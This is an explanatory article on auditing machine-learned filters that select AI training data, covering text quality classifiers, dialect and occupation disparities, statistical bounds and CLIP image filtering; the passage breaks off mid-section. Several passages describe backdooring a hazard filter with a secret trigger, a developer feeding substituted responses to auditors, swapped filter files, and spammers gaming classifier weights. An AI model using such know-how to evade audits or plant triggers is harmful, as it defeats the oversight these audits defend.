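# Auditing machine-learned data filters used in AI training-data pipelines

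## What a learned data filter does and what an audit has to establish

Developers of large AI models collect far more raw text and images than they train on, and they use software to do most of the selection. Some of that software applies fixed rules, such as a ban on pages from listed web addresses. The rest consists of learned filters, which are trained models that score each document or image so that a pipeline can keep or reject it. Many of these filters are meant to improve data quality, but developers also use them for safety. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. An audit of a learned filter gathers evidence about how the filter treats data, ideally evidence that someone outside the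 developer's team could check.

### One page through a pipeline

Suppose a crawler saves a chemistry forum thread in which someone asks how to store hydrogen peroxide and two people answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open language model, gives counts for most of the stages such a page would go through.

A program first extracts the text by stripping out the HTML markup and trying to keep the question and its answers without the menus around them. Fixed rules then remove pages that are obviously unsuitable. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents and dropped pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were very short or very long, had too many symbols or too much repetition, or had no English text. This removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

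Deduplication cut the pool almost as sharply. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained, and removing near-copies as well left 9.8 billion documents. If the peroxide thread appears on three mirror sites with slightly different headers, the pipeline keeps only the most recently crawled copy.

The thread now reaches the quality classifier, a small model that the team had trained on two sets of text. The positive examples were instructions and conversations for AI assistants, plus posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words, and the negative examples were ordinary web text. A forum thread with a clear question and clear answers looks much like the positive examples, so it would probably score well even if the chemistry is wrong.

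A threshold, which in the simplest case is a fixed number, turns the score into a decision to keep or drop the document. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-trillion-token dataset built at IBM using text classifiers that give each document a score between 0 and 1. Anyone who reuses the recipe can change the thresholds. Other pipelines rank pages against each other. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a Reflection AI language model sorted English web text into twenty tiers by quality score and kept the top nine, about 45% of the text. Under a ranking, whether the peroxide thread is kept depends on the rest of the pool, so it can be kept in one crawl and dropped from the next with the same score.

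Learned filters can remove a large share of the data. In the web text that Reflection AI reports in detail, classifiers removed half of what remained after rule-based filtering and deduplication. Some learned filters are documented under other headings, so an auditor who took the headings literally would miss them. The Olmo team lists its language check among the heuristics, but the check is a small trained classifier. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), another model report, lists two trained models under rule-based cleaning, one that recognises English and Chinese and one that flags sensitive content.

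### Kinds of learned filter

*ReScraper* (2026) points out that a fixed rule applies the same cut-off to every page. A learned method gets its standard from examples, and both what it learns and how much of that an auditor can recover depend on the kind of model.

The kind of filter that takes the least compute is a linear text classifier, which developers usually build with the open-source library fastText. The DCLM project's widely reused quality classifier is one example. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every word, averages the vectors of the words on a page and multiplies the average by a final set of weights. Because these steps use only addition and multiplication, the score for a page of N words simplifies to σ((c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N), where σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each c is the fixed contribution of one word, so "peroxide" has the same c on every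 page.

An auditor who has the weights of a linear classifier can list its vocabulary in order of contribution. This is worth doing, and no other kind of filter allows it. But the list can run to millions of entries, and fastText can also store word pairs in shared slots, so that unrelated pairs share a single number. Nobody can tell from such a list which pages will cross the threshold, so the auditor has to run the pages through the filter to find out.

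A fine-tuned encoder is a neural network, often derived from Google's BERT, that processes a passage as a whole and that a developer has trained further on labelled examples. The sensitive-content classifier in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* is one example. BERT's standard version has about 110 million weights. How much a word such as "peroxide" adds to the score depends on all the other words around it, so there is no fixed list of word contributions that an auditor could print.

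Image pipelines mostly rely on an image-text similarity model such as OpenAI's CLIP. The model has two networks, one for images and one for captions, trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption. The filter scores each pair by the similarity of its two vectors, and the pipeline drops pairs that score below a threshold. The score reflects what the model learned about which captions go with which images, not an explicit definition of a good image.

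The last kind of filter is a prompted language model. To keep personal data out of a collection of academic PDFs, the Olmo team asked Google's Gemma 3 model whether the first page of each document contained sensitive personal information, asked a smaller version of the model what type of document it was, and used rules to combine the answers. This removed 4.9% of the documents. An auditor can at least read the prompt, but can't tell from it how the model will handle an unusual case, such as a scanned bank statement in a thesis appendix.

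Prompting a large model on billions of pages is expensive, so developers often use it as an annotator model. It labels a sample of pages, and a small filter learns from the labels. Emami Gohari and colleagues had a large Mixtral model grade 600,000 web documents from 1 to 5 for educational value, then trained a fastText classifier. The positive examples were 10,000 documents graded 4 or 5 and 190,000 synthetic documents, and the negative examples were 200,000 documents graded 1 or 2. The classifier was therefore trained to reproduce any consistent error in the Mixtral grades.

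### Three questions and the access they need

An auditor may want to know whether a filter does its stated job, whether it does anything else, and whether it is the filter the developer approved. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

They also need different kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see scores, and white-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Pipeline records, which show which filter file ran over which data at which threshold, also belong in this category.

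Black-box access is enough for much of the work of checking whether a filter does its stated job. The auditor needs a reference set (items whose correct treatment is known independently of the filter), the filter's scores on it, and the threshold in use. The reference set is the difficult part. Experts can more or less agree on whether a page explains how to make a nerve agent, but "quality" is harder to agree on. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) say that they have no ground truth for quality and use the word only for whatever their classifier scores highly.

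Reflection AI tested its own and other developers' filters on a small set of hand-picked web pages whose quality it considered unambiguous. It measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing would score 0.5. FineWeb-Edu, a popular classifier for educational value, scored 0.52, and Reflection AI's own scored 0.91. FineWeb-Edu's low score at least partly reflects a different view of what a filter should select. Reflection AI chose the pages to probe particular failures, such as low rankings for well-written pages on taboo subjects, but a filter designed to find textbook-like pages can rank those low and still be working as intended.

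Checking whether a filter also does something else is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Some side effects are accidental. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models on differently filtered data and found that removing low-quality pages made the models better at most tasks but also more likely to produce toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier note in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that little research exists on how harm-reduction filters affect groups that already face discrimination.

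Other side effects are deliberate. Poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. The planted examples may make a filter worse overall, or they may install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. A hazard filter with a backdoor could remove weapons recipes as intended but let through any that contain a certain odd phrase.

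Black-box access lets an auditor test for side effects the auditor has thought of, but it is poorly suited to finding backdoors, which Casper and colleagues list among the failures that ordinary test sets miss. More access helps, though not uniformly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps in how they treated two groups, then trained simulated auditors to estimate those gaps. More queries and a larger auditing model improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. This is encouraging for auditors who want to measure whose pages a filter removes, but these classifiers took five numbers as input rather than a web page. Deeper access seems to help more with finding hidden behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training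 data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. The first team's access to training data matters in that comparison because white-box access typically excludes it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes.

An auditor also has to establish that the filter tested is the one the pipeline runs. An approved filter can pass every test on the auditor's machine while the pipeline runs a different one, because an insider has swapped the file or someone has lowered the threshold. Querying a copy or inspecting its weights can't rule this out. The auditor needs pipeline records that tie the tested file to the training run, such as a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The scores the auditor receives may also be false. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers an audit query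 with the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive for catching the substitution.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders have highly limited access to model internals, training data and source code at leading AI companies, and that developers decide whether to grant any access at all.

### Why accuracy misleads when target content is rare

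Target content is whatever a filter is meant to remove. The base rate is target content's share of the pool before filtering. Recall is the share of target content that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed items that are target content. The numbers below are invented and describe a pool of a million pages in which one page in a thousand is hazardous, and a filter that removes 90% of the hazardous pages and 1% of the harmless ones.

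| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Kept | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve removed pages were harmless. Accuracy, the share of all pages that the filter treats correctly, is 99.0%, but this mostly reflects how rare the hazard is. A filter that removed nothing would score 99.9%, because it would treat all 999,000 harmless pages correctly.

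Precision depends on the base rate of the test set. If an auditor tests the same filter on a reference set that is half hazardous and half harmless, precision comes out at 99%. Precision is therefore not very informative unless the developer also reports the test set's base rate.

Recall is harder to check than precision. To estimate precision, an auditor can read a random sample of the removed pages. Recall depends on the hazardous pages the filter missed, which in the table make up about one in 9,900 of the kept pages. Someone who reads a thousand kept pages at random has a 90% chance of finding none, so audits of recall rely heavily on reference sets of known hazardous items. Even a small miss rate matters in a pool the size of Olmo's 9.7 billion web pages, where the same base rate and recall would leave 970,000 hazardous pages in the training data.

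A stricter threshold catches more of the hundred missed pages but also throws out more harmless ones. The documentation for Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used, recommends a threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals.

### What a clean test supports

If an auditor feeds a filter 300 known hazardous pages and it removes every one, its miss rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Removing all 300 pages therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%, or recall above about 99%.

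The rule follows from the chance of n trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact counts: 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many test items, which is a burden when experts have to write or verify hazardous documents by hand.

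If the filter keeps all 300 harmless pages that an auditor runs through it, its false-removal rate is probably below 1%. That bound may also be weaker than it sounds, because the filter in the table removes 1% of harmless pages and its precision is 8%.

A clean result gives almost no information about very rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% in a test of 520 prompts. A clean run is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would afterward give the higher rate a probability of about 44%.

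The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases of concern. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials, since this can materially understate the uncertainty. Counting 300 hazardous pages as independent trials creates the same problem if an auditor produced them by rewording ten originals.

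The bound applies only to pages that resemble the 300 tested, and an attacker can exploit that limit. If the 300 pages are ordinary weapons recipes in English, the bound doesn't cover the same recipes in Portuguese or in the comments of a computer program. If someone has given the filter a backdoor triggered by a particular string of characters, none of the 300 pages contains that string, so the audit hasn't tested the backdoor at all.

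## Text quality classifiers: what their scores reward and whose pages they remove

The fastText classifier from DCLM and the FineWeb-Edu classifier have shaped much of the open web text available for training language models. Anyone can download them and run them on any page. Their developers started from different ideas of a good page, but both classifiers' "quality" scores depend a good deal on format, style and topic.

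### Building the two classifiers

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM, a testbed in which every participant trains the same kind of language model with the same settings and changes only the training data, so differences between the finished models should come mostly from the data. The raw material is a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Li and colleagues tried several ways of filtering it, and a small fastText classifier gave the best results.

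DataComp-LM trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad according to their source, without anyone judging them individually. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for AI assistants, and from high-scoring posts on the ELI5 forum. The bad examples were a random sample of web text already cleaned with the rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb. Many of those "bad" pages must be good, so the classifier learned to tell two collections apart. The pipeline keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents, which leaves 3.8 trillion tokens.

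*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers used Llama 3 70B to score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a prompt that awards points for each criterion a page meets. The developers then trained an encoder with about 110 million weights to predict these scores, so they did not use separate sets of positive and negative examples. The encoder can take in only 512 tokens at once, fewer than many articles contain. The usual threshold is a score of 3, which according to Emami Gohari and colleagues keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, the parent dataset, or about 9%. A looser version of FineWeb-Edu has 5.4 trillion tokens.

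Other developers have reused both filters, sometimes together. The GneissWeb dataset uses DCLM's classifier unchanged alongside IBM's own. Zyda-2, a five-trillion-token dataset, merges FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's output with two other collections and then filters the mixture again. Nemotron-CC, another large web dataset, uses two educational classifiers built on the same base encoder as FineWeb-Edu's. The Olmo team's quality classifier was trained on positive examples much like DCLM's. A quirk in either original filter can therefore carry over into datasets whose developers never examined it.

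### Reading a fastText score

An auditor can partly read DCLM's classifier from its weights. The classifier is linear. It gives each n-gram (a single word or a pair of neighbouring words) a fixed contribution, averages the contributions in a text, and turns the mean into a probability with the function σ.

Suppose a page has four n-grams, which contribute 2.0, 0.5, −0.3 and −1.0. Their sum is 1.2 and their mean is 0.3, so the probability of "good" is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. The auditor can see that the first n-gram raises the probability above 0.5, because without it the other three average −0.27 and the probability drops to 0.43. (On a real page, deleting a word would also change the pairs around it.) A spammer can use the same calculation to find which phrases to add to get a page over the threshold.

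Because the classifier averages the contributions of a page's words, very high and very low scores should be more common among short pages, even though page length is not an input. High and low contributions tend to cancel out on a long page, while a page of ten words can consist almost entirely of words with high contributions. Anyone with the weights and a sample of web pages could measure this effect.

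This reading is limited mainly because unrelated word pairs can share a slot, and therefore a contribution. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows ten billion ordered pairs, but fastText has two million slots by default. It assigns each pair to a slot using a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a number. Suppose "step by" has a contribution of 2.0 because it is common in answers to questions. If "parish council" is assigned to the same slot, it also contributes 2.0, although nothing in the training data supports that.

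The auditor can look up the slot for any pair, but can't work back from a slot to a pair. A slot with a suspiciously high value could belong to thousands of pairs, and the model file doesn't record which of them produced the value during training. The practical solution is to look up every pair that occurs in a large sample of web text. This misses pairs that are absent from the sample, which is a problem if the auditor is looking for a rare phrase that someone planted on purpose.

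FineWeb-Edu's encoder can't be read this way, because "mole" can affect the score differently in a chemistry lesson than in a gardening blog. An auditor can delete the word and record how much the score changes, but the result applies only to that page. To find out what the score rewards, the auditor has to experiment on whole pages.

### What the scores reward

The training setup of a DCLM-style classifier already says something about its scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from a standard result in statistics. If a classifier is as accurate as possible and sees equal numbers of both classes, its score for a document x is

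s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is how common such a document is among the positive examples and p_web(x) is how common it is in the raw web data. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of the two.

A document scores higher when documents like it are common among the positive examples, and also when they are rare on the web. Suppose recipes make up 2% of the positive examples and 1% of the web, while geometry puzzles make up 0.5% of the positive examples and 0.05% of the web. The ratio of the two shares is 2 for recipes, which gives a score of 0.67, and 10 for puzzles, which gives a score of 0.91. Puzzles therefore rank higher, even though the positive examples contain four times as many recipes.

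Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained classifiers with several sets of positive examples, used each classifier to keep varying shares of a large web dataset, and trained language models with 350 million weights on what remained. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If filtering helped by selecting text like the positive examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. For most of the sets, the models' predictions improved at first, then got worse as filtering became stricter. With the OpenOrca and KnowledgePile sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the positive examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered data.

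The explanation became clearer when the team divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth. The classifier in effect filters its own positive examples, favouring the ones that least resemble ordinary web text. An auditor therefore can't learn what such a filter selects just by reading the positive examples.

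This side effect can be useful. In another experiment, the team filtered web text with OpenOrca as the positive examples and kept the top 20%. They then used that output as the new positive examples, filtered again and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8% on their test, against 50.1% for one trained on the first, even though the first contained enough text to train on without repeats.

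Classifier scores seem to be good at finding junk but rather poor at ranking pages that are already decent. Nait Saada and colleagues propose that if text A is cleaner than text B, a model trained on A should predict B at least as well as a model trained on B does. This mostly held for text they had damaged by shuffling the words, but not for web documents sorted into bands by classifier score. By this standard, the middle bands beat both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because they are more varied.

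The classifiers also learn accidental differences between the two classes. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web documents, and the classifier trained on it gave short documents higher scores. A first attempt to even out the lengths in the training data didn't remove this bias, but a second did. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile didn't show the bias. These results show that the choice of positive examples can create an unintended preference. They don't establish that DCLM's released filter prefers short pages, because the team tested its own classifiers, which used sentence embeddings instead of fastText.

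In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to DCLM's actual recipe by retraining a fastText classifier with OpenHermes and ELI5 as positive examples and RefinedWeb as negative ones. They then looked at the documents with the highest and lowest scores. Many of the documents given a 0% probability of being good were well-written texts resembling news articles, including a list of companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of those given a 100% probability were noise, and the highest-ranked document was meaningless.

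Seo and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate news with the negative class because news is common on the web and almost absent from question-and-answer collections. They point to the code and mathematics in OpenHermes to explain the result for noise. A small classifier can learn to favor symbols without learning to distinguish working code from gibberish. The averaging step may add to the problem, because a page that repeats one string hundreds of times has little other text to offset that string's contribution.

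These examples are striking, but Seo and colleagues give no counts, so we can't tell how common such mistakes are. They were also presenting a rival filter, and they took their examples from the extremes of the classifier's scores, where embarrassing cases are easy to find for any classifier. A random sample of pages from just above and just below the 10% cut-off would be more informative, since that is where the filter makes its closest decisions.

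Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran a better-controlled test on FineWeb-Edu and the two Nemotron-CC classifiers. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had a large language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They compared each document with its own rewrite, so differences in topic between good and bad pages couldn't affect the result. The average scores were as follows.

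| Classifier | Original | Wikipedia style |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron grades | 1.18 | 1.59 |

A filter acts only at its threshold, so even an average rise of 0.3 points can change which documents it keeps. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report that rewriting moved about 6% of documents from rejection to acceptance by FineWeb-Edu at the usual threshold of 3 (their abstract says about 7%), and about 1% at a threshold of 4. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about a tenth of its raw material, so 6% of all documents would be a large addition. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked, and even without rewriting, the classifier scored some subjects, such as science, much higher than others.

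The rewriting may have made the pages more educational. The model probably removed menus and advertising and may have clarified the argument, so a reader might learn more from the new version. The instructions were to preserve the information, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz concede that automatic rewriting at this scale introduces errors. The experiment therefore shows that presentation alone can change the classifier's decision, but not how many of those changes are mistakes.

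They also had master's students grade 100 documents using the original prompt, with three students per document. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, so part of the inflation seems to come from the annotator model. However, these were the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

### Whose pages the filters remove

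A classifier that gives high scores to question-and-answer pages or encyclopaedic prose also affects people who write differently. This effect is hard to measure because web pages rarely include information about who wrote them. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by using pages on which people and organisations describe themselves.

Lucy and colleagues collected the "about" page and one other random page from each of 10.3 million websites. They used software to extract the site's topic, the author's occupation and the country from the "about" page where possible, then ran the other page through ten filters from earlier language models. They simulated one developer who removes the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and another who keeps only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter that ignored who wrote a page should remove about 10% of every group's pages in the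 first case and keep about 10% in the second.

The rates varied widely by occupation. A classifier modelled on GPT-3's, trained with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as positive examples, removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from realtors' sites. It kept 38% of pages from correspondents' sites in the stricter scenario. Another classifier, trained to recognise pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept 43% of pages from game developers' sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored somewhat lower on all the model-based quality filters, but the relationship was weak.

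In AboutMe, news did well under the classifiers trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to, whereas Seo and colleagues found it near the bottom of their DCLM-style ranking. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is consistent with the idea that a quality classifier gives higher scores to text resembling whatever its developers chose as good examples. AboutMe didn't test DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, but Lucy and colleagues released their dataset, so others could run that test.

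An auditor can compare groups by the share of each group's pages that a filter removes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) report the counts needed to do this for a fixed rule, the blocklist of offensive words used to filter the C4 dataset. They used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Before the blocklist was applied, the dataset had 447,032 such documents out of 395 million. Afterwards it had 280,604 out of 365 million. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language and about 8% of all documents.

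For very strict filters, it is better to compare the share of each group's pages that survives than the share removed. If a filter removes 90% of one group's pages and 95% of another's, the removal rates look similar, but 10% of the first group's pages survive and only 5% of the second's, which halves the second group's presence in the dataset relative to the first. With hundreds of thousands of pages per group, even a difference of a fraction of a percentage point will be statistically significant, so an auditor should report the size of the gap as well as its existence.

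A large gap in removal rates between groups shows that filtering changes who is represented in the data, but the filter may be responding to something other than the group itself, such as the type of page. Suppose a filter removes 30% of product pages and 5% of articles, regardless of region. If product pages make up 20% of one region's pages and 60% of another's, and the rest are articles, the filter removes 10% of the first region's pages and 20% of the second's.

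Lucy and colleagues found that 29% of the websites from East Asia fell into a single low-scoring cluster about equipment. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to separate topic from region, page length and type of author. For the quality classifiers, topic often mattered more than the other factors. For the filters that identify English, pages from Asia still scored lowest after the adjustment. Some of those pages contained a second language, and others were in English but full of names that the software didn't recognise.

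Controlling for topic can show why the gap exists, but an auditor shouldn't use it to dismiss the gap. The second region in the example still loses twice as large a share of its pages as the first, so a model trained on the filtered data will have less text from that region to learn from. Whether that is a problem depends on what the filter was for. A developer who wanted to remove product listings might accept the gap, but one who wanted a model that knows about businesses in East Asia would not.

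A gap in removal rates doesn't show that the removed pages should have been kept. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language review samples of C4, and found that the blocklist had removed many texts the reviewers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, as intended. Of the sampled texts that passed the blocklist, the reviewers judged 29% inappropriate for a model to produce, although they often disagreed with each other about this. They thought 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect. A filter that kept all of these texts would narrow the gap without representing the dialect's speakers well.

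The main filter test in *Data Caricatures* covered 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Deas and colleagues took equal numbers of web documents that their classifier labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia text among their positive examples, which is a little surprising because White Mainstream English is common on Wikipedia.

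The figure of thirteen calls for caution because Deas and colleagues compared average scores, while a pipeline filters pages by a threshold. The same gap in averages has different effects depending on where a developer sets that threshold. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, a cut-off that keeps 10% of the higher-scoring group keeps about 7% of the lower-scoring one. A cut-off that removes only the worst 10% of the higher-scoring group removes 14% of the lower-scoring one.

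The other, more serious problem is the labels. The dialect classifier was built from Twitter data, and when the native speakers checked C4 documents that it had labelled as African American Language with more than 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the test documents had the same fault, some of the filters may have been correctly giving low scores to keyword spam. The documents labelled as African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, and several of the filters may be sensitive to length. The direction of the finding agrees with earlier work on toxicity filters, but the size of the effect is unknown.

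The same labels suggest that filtering has reduced the share of African American Language in the two datasets discussed here. Deas and colleagues found it in about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, roughly thirty times less. Since FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, the educational classifier is the obvious cause. The share is about 0.01% in DCLM's dataset, against 0.12% in RefinedWeb, whose cleaning rules DCLM borrowed. This comparison is less direct because the two datasets also differ in their source crawls and deduplication. In both cases, part of the drop could again come from the removal of keyword spam.

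An auditor could separate the effect of dialect from those of topic and length with a paired test like the Wikipedia experiment, scoring the same passage in two varieties of English. The auditor would need native speakers to write or translate the passages, because a language model might well produce the sort of imitation that Deas and colleagues' reviewers objected to.

### Whether a benchmark gain counts as an audit

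Developers can reply, with good evidence, that the filters work. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting documents using models with 1.4 billion weights. Their main measure, Core, averages scores on 22 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100. A model trained on their RefinedWeb-style data without additional selection scored 27.5. Selecting pages by asking a language model whether each was helpful raised the score to 28.6, and using the fastText classifier instead raised it to 30.2.

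The choice of positive examples mattered even more than the choice of method. The next table shows results for models with about 7 billion parameters, each trained on data selected by a fastText classifier. "Extended" is the average score across all 53 tasks in the testbed.

| Positive examples | Share kept | Core | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 |
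| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia, web pages and books | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 |

These experiments have much of what an audit should have, including a fixed training recipe, public code and data, and a clear baseline. Li and colleagues also checked whether test questions had leaked into the best dataset. When they removed passages that overlapped with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects, the model's score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. They did not have the computing budget to measure properly how much results vary between runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

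Auditors also have some reason to trust benchmarks over their own taste. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. A model may learn something from a page that looks like rubbish to a reader and nothing new from an elegant essay. If a filter's stated purpose is to produce a better model, the most direct check available is to train a model on the data it keeps and test it, and the odd examples Seo and colleagues found don't overturn the result.

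That gain describes the dataset as a whole, though, and a developer who looks only at average scores can approve a filter without noticing losses on particular tasks. Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on unfiltered text and on text chosen by a fastText classifier, this time with Wikipedia and books as positive examples. The filter raised the average score across 20 tests from 5.8 to 7.1, but it lowered the score on problems involving symbols, such as arithmetic and simple algorithms, from 13.2 to 11.9.

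That loss was visible in the test results, but many others can't be, because no benchmark covers them. The Core and Extended tasks are mostly in standard English, and many are questions with short answers, which is also the format of DCLM's positive examples. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the text such classifiers select moves closer to common benchmarks as filtering gets stricter, and they conclude that the method is best seen as a way of aligning data with the evaluations. The benchmarks measure skills that people want, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But the filter and the benchmarks favor similar text, so a good result can't reveal what both leave out.

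If a dialect accounts for one document in a thousand and a filter removes every one, the model loses only 0.1% of its training data, and its score on a benchmark with no questions in that dialect will hardly change. Deas and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to keep African American Language, because they choose data to do well on benchmarks that are unlikely to contain it.

If a filter is meant to raise scores on particular benchmarks, a gain on those benchmarks is good evidence that it works. The gain offers almost no evidence about the filter's other effects, and none about which pages it misclassified. To find out whether removing a group's pages harms that group, researchers would have to train one model with the pages and one without, then test both on text and questions from the group's members. None of these five audits includes that experiment.

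## Image filters in DataComp and LAION-5B: two audits by outsiders

Developers of image models also start from Common Crawl and use learned filters to cut it down. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) re-ran CLIP, the main filter behind the DataComp image dataset, and measured whose images it removed. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that its filters should have caught. Neither audit needed the developers' permission, because the datasets were public. Thiel could check the data against independent lists of images that clearly didn't belong there, but Hong and colleagues had no comparable list for judging CLIP's decisions.

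### How a CLIP filter scores a pair

The captions in these datasets are mostly alt text, which web developers add to an image for people who can't see it. Researchers call CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption embeddings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them,

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u is the image's embedding, v is the caption's, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. If embeddings had only two entries, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and most well-matched pairs score far below 1.

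The non-profit LAION kept image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score above 0.3 for its LAION-400M dataset and above 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp's developers kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. That cut-off is 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so an auditor who knows the threshold but not the version can't reproduce the filter.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million English image-caption pairs, which it has not released. The score depends on what CLIP learned from those pairs, so it is an imperfect measure of quality. An accurate caption in Thai may score low because CLIP learned from English captions. A family photo captioned "Grandma's birthday, everyone made it" may also score low, because little of what the caption says is visible in the picture.

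Commercial captions have an advantage in this score because shops write them partly for search engines and name what is in the picture. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, gives the example of a picture of sunglasses with the alt text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". The score also doesn't measure whether a pair is acceptable, so an insulting or obscene caption can score well if it matches the image.

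OpenAI's documentation lists any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope, and Hong and colleagues argue that this includes filtering data for a deployed model. They also cite evidence that CLIP models that recognise images better don't always filter data better, which has led some researchers to train dedicated "data filtering networks".

### What CLIP filtering kept in DataComp

DataComp's raw pool has 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Hong and colleagues used the small version, with 12.8 million, and applied the larger CLIP model at the 0.243 threshold, which kept 3.84 million, or 30%. They then compared groups' pass rates (the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept), much as the text audits did.

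The pool has no information about the people who appear in the images or wrote the captions, so Hong and colleagues had to infer it from words in the captions, face-analysis software, and the language and location of the website.

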